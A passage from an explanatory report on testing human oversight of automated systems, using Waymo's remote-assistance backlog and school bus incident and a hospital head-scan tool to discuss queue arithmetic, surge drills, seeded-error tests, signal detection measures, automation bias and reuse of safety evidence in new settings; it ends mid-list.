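Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively", with fewer requests to human agents. It also added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. The alert is clearly an improvement. The first change shortens the queue by removing human checks, which is fine if the agents nearly always said yes, but not if they regularly kept cars from going at the wrong moment. Waymo hasn't published how often an agent's answer changed what a car did.

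Junctions where the traffic lights have failed can be difficult even for a car that drives cautiously. Police often direct traffic by hand there, as they did on 20 December. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). There is no public evidence that the update after the blackout caused this problem.

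### How a queue uses up the time

A rough calculation shows how quickly a team of agents can fall behind. In February 2026 Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose that half of those cars (1,500) each send one request within the same ten minutes, and that an agent takes one minute to answer each request.

In ten minutes, 70 agents can answer 70 × 10 = 700 requests. The other 800 cars are still waiting, and at 70 answers a minute the agents need another 800 / 70 ≈ 11 minutes to clear the queue. The last car to send a request waits all 11 minutes. If it has stopped in a junction, an ambulance may well arrive before an agent answers.

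More generally, if *N* requests arrive evenly over *T* minutes, and *a* agents take *s* minutes for each, the extra time needed to clear the queue is

*Ns*/*a* − *T*,

or zero if the result is negative. If each answer takes two minutes, the extra time rises from 11 minutes to about 33. To avoid a queue altogether at one minute per answer, Waymo would need 150 agents.

The real situation could be better or worse than this. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before an agent answers, which would shorten the queue. But the 70 agents cover every city, and each may handle only the types of request they are certified for. Smith also points out that stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, so they may have had to be freed in a particular order. He thinks a poor system for sorting requests can cause worse delays than the staff shortage alone.

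Waymo's published figures don't explain the backlog. The company told Congress that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means ten seconds, 70 agents could answer 7,000 requests, one for every dark signal the cars crossed, in about 17 minutes. But the delays were so bad that Waymo suspended service almost an hour after they began. Perhaps the answers took much longer than usual, far fewer agents were available, or the cars sent many more requests than there were crossings. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

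### Drills

An organisation can find out how its oversight fails before an emergency happens, most simply by running a surge drill. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it could send recorded requests to a full shift of agents at a steadily rising rate until the answers come too late. This would show the rate at which the team falls behind, and the company could set its trigger for suspending service well below that rate. The emergency hotline and the crews who retrieve cars should take part, because both can have queues of their own.

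Lost connections need a separate drill. The December blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo says its cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. Cutting off hundreds of cars at once in a simulation, with traffic lights out and kerbs full, would test this better than cutting off one car on a quiet street with plenty of room at the kerb. Testers could then check the simulation against a few real cars on a closed road.

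To test thin staffing, the company can repeat the surge drill at the quietest hour of the night with one of its centres offline. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, but only staff in the United States handle the most complex cases, such as collisions and dealing with the police. Losing an American centre could therefore do more damage than the number of missing staff suggests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. A drill could test whether it does this soon enough.

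Real emergencies tend to combine these problems, so at least one drill should too. The hospital could stage a night when patients from two road accidents arrive together, the consultant doesn't answer the phone and the network is slow.

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to require robotaxi companies to hold exercises in which their staff and city staff talk through an emergency, and exercises on the road when a city requests them. The requirements would increase with fleet size, and companies would have to update their plans as they expand. Koopman went further, saying in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake.

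Linking the drills to fleet size makes sense because their results go out of date quickly. Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November 2026. In the example above, if half of the larger fleet sent requests, the same 70 agents would need 22 extra minutes instead of 11.

A storm on 18 November 2026 tested Waymo's response again. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo seems to have acted earlier in the emergency this time, but not early enough to keep those cars from getting stuck.

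### What the companies withheld

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles how their remote assistance works. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to say how often people step in to help the vehicles. Waymo also withheld detailed incident logs, its ratios of operators to vehicles and its internal procedures, including those for when the connection fails.

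The companies did provide some figures on *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Latency is a serious safety issue for remote driving, where a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. Markey's office treats it as one here too, but it matters much less when an agent only advises a stationary car, because a quarter of a second is a tiny part of an 11-minute wait.

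To check whether a company has enough agents, an outsider needs the quantities in the queue formula: how many requests arrive in the busiest minutes, how long each answer takes during those minutes, and how many qualified agents are on duty. Waymo's figures of 70 agents and an average of "a matter of seconds" aren't enough, because an average over millions of ordinary miles reveals little about the worst hour. San Francisco has also had trouble getting the information it needs from Waymo. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. SFMTA says Waymo's confidentiality claims also keep the city from seeing where each stop happened and how long it lasted, which it needs to plan ambulance routes.

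The companies mainly argue that competitors could learn from this information. Waymo adds that the raw number of requests isn't a meaningful measure, because the software resolves most of them by itself. Both points have some merit, but neither justifies withholding the figures from everyone. A regulator could examine them in confidence, or an independent tester could run a surge drill and publish only the request rate at which answers started arriving late. The figures would still not show whether the answers were right. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information.

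## Testing whether people notice the system's errors

The school bus incident happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, without a crash, while the stop arms were still out.

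The agent's answer was wrong, but a test of whether people can intervene in time could have counted this as a success because the agent answered and the car acted on the answer. To find out how often this happens, a tester has to count people's mistakes, and the easiest number to collect is a poor measure of them.

### Two teams that override equally often

A system can easily log how often people override it, but this *override rate* doesn't by itself show how well they notice its errors. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. Two teams each check every output, and each team overrides 250.

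| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs caught | 180 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 70 of 9,800 | 240 of 9,800 |
| Override rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 5% |
| False override rate | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.7 | 0.3 |

Someone who overrides 250 outputs at random would catch about 5 errors, and team B does barely better. If every override either corrects a wrong result or makes a right one wrong, team B also raises the number of wrong results from 200 to 430, so the organisation would be better off without the team.

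*Signal detection theory*, a standard model in psychology, combines the detection rate and the false override rate into one measure. It assumes that each output makes the overseer more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the amount varies, so the suspicion from correct outputs and from wrong ones forms two overlapping bell curves. The overseer rejects any output that arouses more than a certain amount, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

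d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate).

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. For team A, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.45) ≈ 3.7. For team B, it is −1.64 − (−1.97) ≈ 0.3. A team that couldn't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all would score 0.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check AI recommendations, points out that an overseer's results can change because of a change in d′ or in the criterion, and that the two call for different remedies. Under the draft claims for the hospital's night shift, the doctor must catch about 90% of the missed bleeds that reach the screen and reject at most 2% of the tool's correct results, which takes a d′ of about 3.3. A doctor with a d′ of 2.5 can't do both. If she rejects only 2% of the correct results, she catches about 67% of the missed bleeds,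 and to catch 90% she would have to reject about 11% of the correct results. Urging her to be more suspicious would lead her to catch more missed bleeds but also to reject more correct results. To reduce both kinds of mistake, she needs something like a clearer display, better training or more time per scan.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of AI assistance usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and that neither measure shows whether a new design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

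The formula needs a correction when a test contains few errors, because a person may catch them all and z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual one, which adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors. Twenty catches out of 20 then count as 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. A tester should still report both rates alongside d′, because missed bleeds harm patients whatever the value of d′.

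### Planting errors

In ordinary work, people usually learn of an error only if someone notices it. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, gives encouraging evidence that cardiologists who oversee a language model identify most of its hallucinations (details it made up). They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, but that figure can't include any they overlooked.

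A *seeded error* is a wrong output that the tester inserts on purpose, so the correct answer is known in advance. The tester chooses the errors, hides them among ordinary cases, scores the responses and then debriefs the overseers.

The test should use errors that the new setting is likely to produce. For the night shift, the best source is the emergency department's own scans where the tool missed a bleed that doctors diagnosed later. If there are too few of these, the hospital can take scans with known bleeds from patients who moved during the scan or had earlier brain surgery, and change the tool's result to "clear".

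Errors that people invent for a test tend to be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that began with a list of 62 types of error and planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempts were so basic that the AI models soon found them, and making good ones required deleting text as well as changing it. Missing information is probably harder for people to notice too. If the system flags a bleed that isn't there, a doctor can look at the spot and see nothing, but if it misses a bleed, there is no mark to draw her attention.

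A planted error must also be a real error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot flaws in machine learning experiments, human reviewers compare the original design with the altered one and choose the sounder before they learn what the flaw is. They then judge the flaw valid, ambiguous or invalid. The hospital could have two senior radiologists check its seeded scans in a similar way and drop any they disagree about. Otherwise the test might penalise the night doctor for a reasonable reading.

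It is hard to plant errors that people won't recognise as tests. Airports project fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the resulting images. They judged that 34% contained visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the weapon appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. In the hospital, an old date or a different scanner's image quality could give a seeded scan away.

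The seeded errors also have to reach a person. Some airports use software that clears simple X-ray images without showing them to a screener. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids this software from clearing an image that contains a projected threat. This rule makes sense for testing screeners, but their scores then don't cover real weapons in bags the software wrongly clears. A hospital would create the same gap if it showed doctors seeded scans in a department where they never normally see scans the system marks "clear".

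To score the test, the hospital records whether the doctor noticed each seeded error, judged it correctly and acted on it. Once it knows the true diagnoses, it also counts how often doctors overrode the tool on ordinary scans when the tool was right. In the debrief, it tells the doctors which errors were seeded and asks what they were thinking when they missed one. Without a debrief, they may keep believing that the tool made the seeded errors itself, and trust it too little.

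### In a test environment or during live work

AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode that works only in test environments. The deployer uses it before release and later for training, with data and cases like those in real use. In one example from AESIA's guide, the system proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with an insulin pump, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA wants the mode kept out of live use because a forced error could lead to a real one. If the doctor missed the planted dose, a patient might inject it.

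Airports do the opposite. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its officers this way every day while they screen real passengers, according to TSA's *Threat Image Projection*. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists the fictitious threats approved for screening equipment in the UK. In an early American version, if a screener missed a fictitious threat, the conveyor belt stopped and the screener got a message about the miss, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

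The safety argument for live testing is that the test gun exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets no weapon onto an aircraft. Real threats are so rare that without live testing, screeners would get almost no practice or feedback, and their employers would have almost no data on their performance. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average detection rate of 88% at the airport they studied. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work.

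Both policies suit their settings, because a missed insulin dose can hurt someone and a missed picture of a gun can't. Live seeding is reasonable if it never changes a real person's result, the system withdraws every missed error before anyone acts on it, and the test doesn't take time that someone else needs. The hospital should therefore never change a real patient's result from "bleed" to "clear", but it could add a fictitious patient with an old scan and reveal the test as soon as the doctor signs the report.

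The time condition is harder to meet because reading a scan takes 8 to 14 minutes, and a real patient may be waiting. The hospital could pause the seeding when the department is busy, but then it would learn nothing about the hours when the doctor is most likely to miss a bleed. To test those hours, it needs to run a simulated shift with a realistic workload on a copy of the system.

### How many errors a test needs

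Suppose a doctor catches exactly 95% of errors. The chance that she catches two in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that she catches *n* in a row is 0.95^*n*. A doctor who catches fewer than 95% has a smaller chance. So if the hospital wants at most a 5% risk of passing a doctor whose detection rate is 95% or lower, it needs

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The doctor therefore has to catch all 59 errors. To allow one miss, the hospital adds the chance of exactly one miss, *n* × 0.05 × 0.95^(*n*−1), and needs 93 errors to bring the total down to 5%. The same method works for other thresholds.

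| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Mistakes allowed | Cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate of at least 95% | 0 | 59 errors |
| Detection rate of at least 95% | 1 | 93 errors |
| Detection rate of at least 99% | 0 | 299 errors |
| False override rate of at most 2% | 0 | 149 correct outputs |

Results from smaller tests can look more impressive than they are. If people catch all 20 errors in a test, that shows only that their detection rate is at least about 86%.

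Good overseers often fail these tests. A doctor who catches 99% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 59, and a 76% chance of passing the version that allows one miss in 93 errors. The hospital will want to let her try again, but retries make the test easier for everyone to pass. A doctor whose true rate is 95% has a 5% chance of passing the 59-error test once, and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Choosing a larger test beforehand and allowing a few misses is better than allowing retries.

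The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of a catch is the same each time. Real tests can easily break these assumptions. If the 59 errors are small variations on five scans, a doctor who recognises the pattern will catch them all, and the hospital has in effect tested only five errors. If one doctor catches 59 errors, the hospital still knows little about the nine colleagues who share the night shift. If nine doctors catch every error and the tenth catches half, the average detection rate is 95%, but patients who arrive on the tenth doctor's nights get much less protection. The hospital should vary the errors, doctors and nights, and look at the results for each doctor and each type of error as well as the total.

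The tool misses about 20 bleeds a year in 2,000 night scans, so only 1% of scans contain a missed bleed for the doctor to catch. A test with 59 missed bleeds at their natural frequency would need 5,900 night scans, which would take almost three years to accumulate. Any quicker test has to make errors more common than they are in real work, which changes how people behave.

### Why people do better in tests than at work

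People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew what share of the cells was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms.

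An overseer who misses a larger share of errors at work than in a test is not necessarily careless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a checker rejects an output. It multiplies the odds that the output is correct by how bad it is to reject a correct output relative to missing an error. If half the outputs are wrong, the odds are 1 to 1, and if 1% are wrong, they are 99 to 1. So unless missing an error is vastly worse than rejecting a correct output, a sensible overseer will want stronger evidence at work than in a test where half the cases are wrong.

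A doctor might catch 95% of errors in that kind of test, with a false override rate of 5%. If she raises her criterion by one standard deviation when she returns to ordinary work, her detection rate falls to 74% and her false override rate to 0.4%, with no change in d′. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports this kind of shift when targets appear in 2% of images instead of 50%, and *XRIndex* also concludes that rarity affects the criterion but apparently not d′. Some other studies found that d′ changes too, so a hospital can't reliably correct a test score by assuming that only the criterion changes.

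More checkers don't always help. In the experiment with 10% cancerous cells, Epping and colleagues found that a majority vote of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did. This happens because most of the group must catch the same error. If three people each catch 40% of errors independently, at least two of them catch the same error only 35% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop an output, they catch 78% of errors, though they also reject more correct outputs. People who see the same rare errors tend to develop the same bias, so their mistakes are rarely independent.

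Planted errors can change how common errors seem. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people label cells on a medical crowdsourcing platform. The platform mixed images with known answers in with the unlabelled ones, and gave feedback only on the known images. The unlabelled set was always 20% cancerous. When 20% of the known images were also cancerous, people missed more than a third of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. When 50% of the known images were cancerous, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

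Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found a similar benefit when students searched screens of letters for a rare T or O. In one experiment, 81 students detected 68.7% of real targets in ordinary work and 74.4% when the researchers had mixed in planted targets, with no increase in false alarms. But an earlier experiment, with 160 students, found no benefit for a letter that was never among the planted targets. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers had planted most often, which may explain the lack of benefit.

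Letters are much simpler than head scans, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but its direction still matters for anyone planning a test. A hospital that plants errors for a month and then stops has measured the doctors at their most alert. Airports partly avoid this problem because they never stop testing. If the hospital plants only large bleeds, it may improve the doctors' detection of large bleeds and learn nothing about small ones.

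People may also try harder when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall, although they still missed more targets when targets were rare. The hospital should tell its doctors that tests will happen, since secret tests would damage trust, but it needn't tell them when. If it spreads 59 seeded errors over a year, about 4% of the night scans will contain a missed bleed instead of 1%. The results will still overstate how well the doctors catch errors, but much less than an afternoon in a test room where half the scans contain a missed bleed.

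### When the machine's answer is the problem

People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they work without AI. Automation bias is an additional effect of seeing the machine's answer, and estimates of its size vary widely between experiments.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review warns against applying these figures to clinical practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The readers also had to choose among several categories, which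 requires finer judgment than deciding whether a scan shows a bleed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a much smaller effect. Medical experts judged whether a measurement on tissue images was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The paper counts those 38 as automation bias, which is about 7% of assessments. Under time pressure, the bias was no more frequent, but the resulting mistakes were larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't the share of the AI's errors that people accepted, and subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a detection rate.

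Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on a task unlike their own. Evidence of the bias was weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real job. This is encouraging for the hospital, but it doesn't remove the need for the test. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. Experience also seems to matter. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised study of breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists,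 in which those at the higher level of training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias. The sample was small and the cases were written descriptions, but the result is a reason for caution about leaving a junior doctor alone with the tool.

Making corrections easy may also help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The night doctor has to wake a consultant before she can override the tool. A test that lets her override it with one click would leave out that effort and give too high a detection rate.

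Most of these experiments test whether people follow wrong advice. The hospital's main worry is that the system will fail to raise an alarm and people will do nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, found that both groups switched to a wrong AI recommendation in fewer than 10% of cases. It didn't test missed alarms, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

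The hospital can measure the tool's effect on its own doctors by giving them scans with bleeds, some with no result from the tool and some wrongly marked "clear". It swaps the two sets between doctors so that the scans are equally difficult in both conditions. If the doctors find 90% of the bleeds without the tool and 70% when the scans are wrongly marked "clear", the wrong result lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The doctors would miss the other 10% even without the tool, so teaching them about automation bias won't help with those.

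### Which test would have caught the school bus mistake

Waymo had tried to fix its school bus problem before the January incident. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 cars to update their software, and it tested the software with school buses in Austin, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The company blamed a software issue for earlier cases in which cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). But testing the software alone couldn't have revealed the error in January, when the car stopped correctly and sent a relevant question to an agent, who gave the wrong answer.

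A seeded test of the agents could have revealed it. Waymo would send them recorded video of stopped school buses, hidden among ordinary requests, with the same question its cars send. The signals would be active in some recordings and off in others, so an agent couldn't pass by always giving the same answer. The light, angle and traffic should also vary between recordings. Three other vehicles passed the bus in Austin after the Waymo car stopped, and another passed it before the agent replied. An agent who sees that might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the bus isn't loading.

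This explanation is unconfirmed. The NTSB is still investigating, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The wording of the question could also be the cause, because "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Waymo could test this by splitting the question in two for half of the agents and comparing the two groups' mistakes.

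A test that measured only whether agents correct the car's errors would miss this case, because the car had made no error until the agent answered. In effect, the agent overrode a correct decision to stop. The test therefore has to include many cases in which the car is right but uncertain.

The test would also have to be large. If agents answered 59 such questions without a mistake, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that they are right at least 95% of the time. With 299 correct answers and no mistakes, it could claim 99%. But if its cars sent agents the question 1,000 times a year while a bus's signals were active, a 1% error rate would still mean 10 illegal passes of a bus with children getting on or off. To show 99.9%, Waymo would need 2,995 correct answers without a mistake. Changing the procedure might be more practical, for example by requiring a second agent to answer separately,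 so that one person's "No" can't release a car that has stopped for a possible school bus. Some cars would then wait longer than necessary behind parked buses, and the extra questions would lengthen the agents' queue on busy days.

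## Recognising a new setting and deciding how much earlier evidence counts

Tests with hundreds of seeded errors are expensive, so an organisation that moves a system somewhere new will want to reuse its existing results. It first has to notice that the setting is new, which is easy to miss. A manager who extends the head-scan tool to the emergency department may think of this as using the same tool for more patients.

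### Describing the approved conditions

Makers of self-driving cars write down the conditions in which a car should be able to drive itself, and call them its *operational design domain*, or operational domain for short. The EU's aviation safety agency has adopted the idea for machine learning. Its definition, quoted in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. UN News reports in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026. The draft rules required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and their speed limits, weather and light, and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

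Two details of the driving version are useful in a hospital. The UN's guidance work, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines the operational domain separately for each feature of the car, so a motorway feature and a parking feature can have different domains. The head-scan tool likewise needs one description for flagging scans and another for reordering the queue, because people oversee those functions differently. Another definition, quoted by DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, includes things that must be present or absent. For the night shift, one requirement is a consultant who answers the phone.

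An operational domain for a car describes roads and weather but usually not the people who oversee the car. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) includes human oversight in the operational domain for software that defends computer networks against attack. It specifies which defensive actions the software may take by itself and when meaningful human intervention must remain possible. A description of approved conditions for human oversight also needs to cover the people involved, with entries for staff, workload and authority.

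People must also be able to check each entry. "Adequate staffing" is too vague, because two managers could look at the same rota and disagree about whether it is adequate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends specifying five things for each condition: the assumption, the signal that tracks it, the limit, the response with its deadline, and the person responsible. The hospital might write the following, again with invented numbers.

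| Assumption | Signal | Limit | Response | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor has time to read each scan | Head scans per hour, from the scanner's log | More than 2 | Send the extra scans to the on-call radiologist within 10 minutes | On-call radiologist |
| The overseer has passed the seeded-error test | Names on the rota, checked before each shift | Any untested doctor | Find a tested doctor before the shift starts | Clinical lead |
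| Overrides get a quick answer | Time until the consultant picks up | More than 5 minutes | Call the second consultant at once | Second consultant |
| About one patient in ten has a bleed | Confirmed diagnoses each month | Below 5% or above 15% | Recalculate the thresholds within a month | Clinical safety officer |

The limits in the last row are wide so that chance variation doesn't trigger unnecessary reviews. The hospital does about 167 night scans a month, of which about 17 show a bleed, and chance alone can easily move that count to 10 or 24. The signals can also fail. The framework for robots lists stale information, wrong thresholds and alert overload among the causes, so the hospital also has to decide what to do if, for example, the scanner's log stops updating.

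A list of permitted conditions can miss a change in how often each one occurs. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use the example of a self-driving car that stays in one city from winter to summer. The roads are the same and it may rain in either season, but the car meets rain, darkness and glare at different rates. They therefore describe a setting by which situations can occur and how often each one does. If rain goes from 5% of trips to 40%, the car is in a new setting, even if its operational domain permits rain.

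### Changes that should trigger a review

Some changes are important enough that someone should review the oversight whenever they happen, without waiting for a signal to cross a limit:

- a new site, where the equipment, the network and the distance to the treating team may differ
- a new population, such as accident victims instead of ward patients
- new staff or a new shift pattern, including the departure of the one person who always answered the phone
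- a higher volume of cases, or more systems for each overseer
- a new software version, whose errors may differ from those that overseers have learned to spot
- a newly connected tool, which may act on an output before an overseer has seen it.

The last of these is easy to overlook because the original system stays the same. If the hospital connects the head-scan tool to software that plans discharges, a "clear" result could start a patient's discharge before the doctor has read the scan. The doctor can still override the result, but has less time to do it.

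The reviewer goes through the written claims and identifies which ones depended on the condition that changed, so a review doesn't have to repeat every test. For example, a new phone rota affects the claim about reaching the consultant, and a new scanner affects the claims about what the doctor sees. Whether the law also requires a new approval is a separate question.

To catch gradual changes, the hospital should compare each month with the conditions it originally approved. If the number of scans grows by 3% a month, a rule that triggers a review when volume rises 10% above the previous month will never trigger one, yet after a year the doctor will have about 43% more scans to read. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also treats more frequent interventions as a possible sign that safety margins are shrinking, even if no single event counts as a failure. In the hospital, more overrides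 could mean that the tool has got worse or that doctors have stopped trusting it, and either would justify a review.

### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss

Software can do part of this work. Dario and colleagues study a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. One kind of monitor checks whether the aircraft's position, speed and weather fall within the operational domain. Another, called *out-of-distribution detection*, flags pictures unlike those used to train the program. A third kind is meant to predict when the program will be wrong, and is needed because the program can fail on a familiar picture or succeed on an unfamiliar one.

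Detecting unfamiliar pictures is difficult. Many detectors reuse what the program learned in training. Some measure how far a picture's *features*, the numbers the program uses to summarise it, are from those of the training pictures. Others check whether the program assigns low confidence to its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither method measures whether a picture comes from a new source.

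Li and colleagues trained a model on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the model's features had a 53.7% chance of rating a random dog as stranger than a random picture of a familiar kind, compared with 50% for guessing. The model had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so it hadn't learned the features that would separate them. Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign of unfamiliar input, because a model can be unsure about a blurry cat and confident that a dog is a truck. The researchers found that larger models and more training data didn't remove the basic problem.

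A detector may still be useful because it could catch a crude change, such as a badly adjusted scanner. But a tool that learned only to separate bleeds from clear scans may have learned nothing about the metal clips left by brain surgery, so a scan that shows them could get an ordinary score.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scans, like a test of the software alone, would miss changes in staffing, authority or incentives that can weaken oversight. Checking the rota would show a staffing change, and staging an override would show whether the doctor still had permission to override. Incentives, such as a reward for emptying the waiting room quickly, may not appear in any record, so someone has to ask the doctors about them, preferably someone who doesn't set their targets.

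An input can also look familiar but mean something else. A scan taken half an hour after a fall can look just like one taken the next day, but a clear result on the earlier scan is less reassuring because some bleeds develop slowly. Similarly, if two hospitals merge their records, and one uses "1" for the most urgent patients while the other uses it for the least urgent, every value will look familiar but one hospital's values will have the wrong meaning. To catch this, someone who knows both settings has to compare what the inputs mean in each.

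### Reusing, discarding or weighting old results

Once the hospital knows the setting has changed, it can count the old results in full, discard them or give them partial weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that existing practice often does one of the first two. Counting the old results in full can lead to overconfidence, while discarding them wastes evidence that was costly to collect.

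Several industries allow the reuse of earlier evidence if the new system or setting is no worse than the old one. US medical device rules use the term "substantial equivalence", and European transport safety uses "globally at least equivalent". But these principles don't specify how much weight to give this judgment when the person making it is only fairly sure.

An assessor can use *conservative Bayesian inference* to give old results partial weight, based on beliefs the assessor can defend. The simplest approach would be to count each old result as a fixed fraction of a new one, but it is hard to defend choosing a half over a third or a tenth.

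Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. If a system has never failed, the choice of prior matters a lot, because a clean record is compatible with many failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that assessors rarely know enough to justify a complete prior. If they fill the gaps with a mathematically convenient curve, they add assumptions that may be dangerously optimistic. The conservative method avoids this in three steps.

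1. State a few beliefs that you can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level."
2. Consider every prior that is consistent with those beliefs. There are infinitely many, but a mathematical proof can identify the worst one for the claim in question.
3. Update the worst prior with the test results and report the confidence it gives. Any other prior consistent with the same beliefs gives at least as much.

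### Why being 90% sure isn't enough

Take an organisation that is 90% sure a system is safe enough at the old site, and also 90% sure that the new site is no worse. For a claim about the new site, the worst prior consistent with these beliefs contains three possibilities:

- 80%: the system is safe enough at both sites
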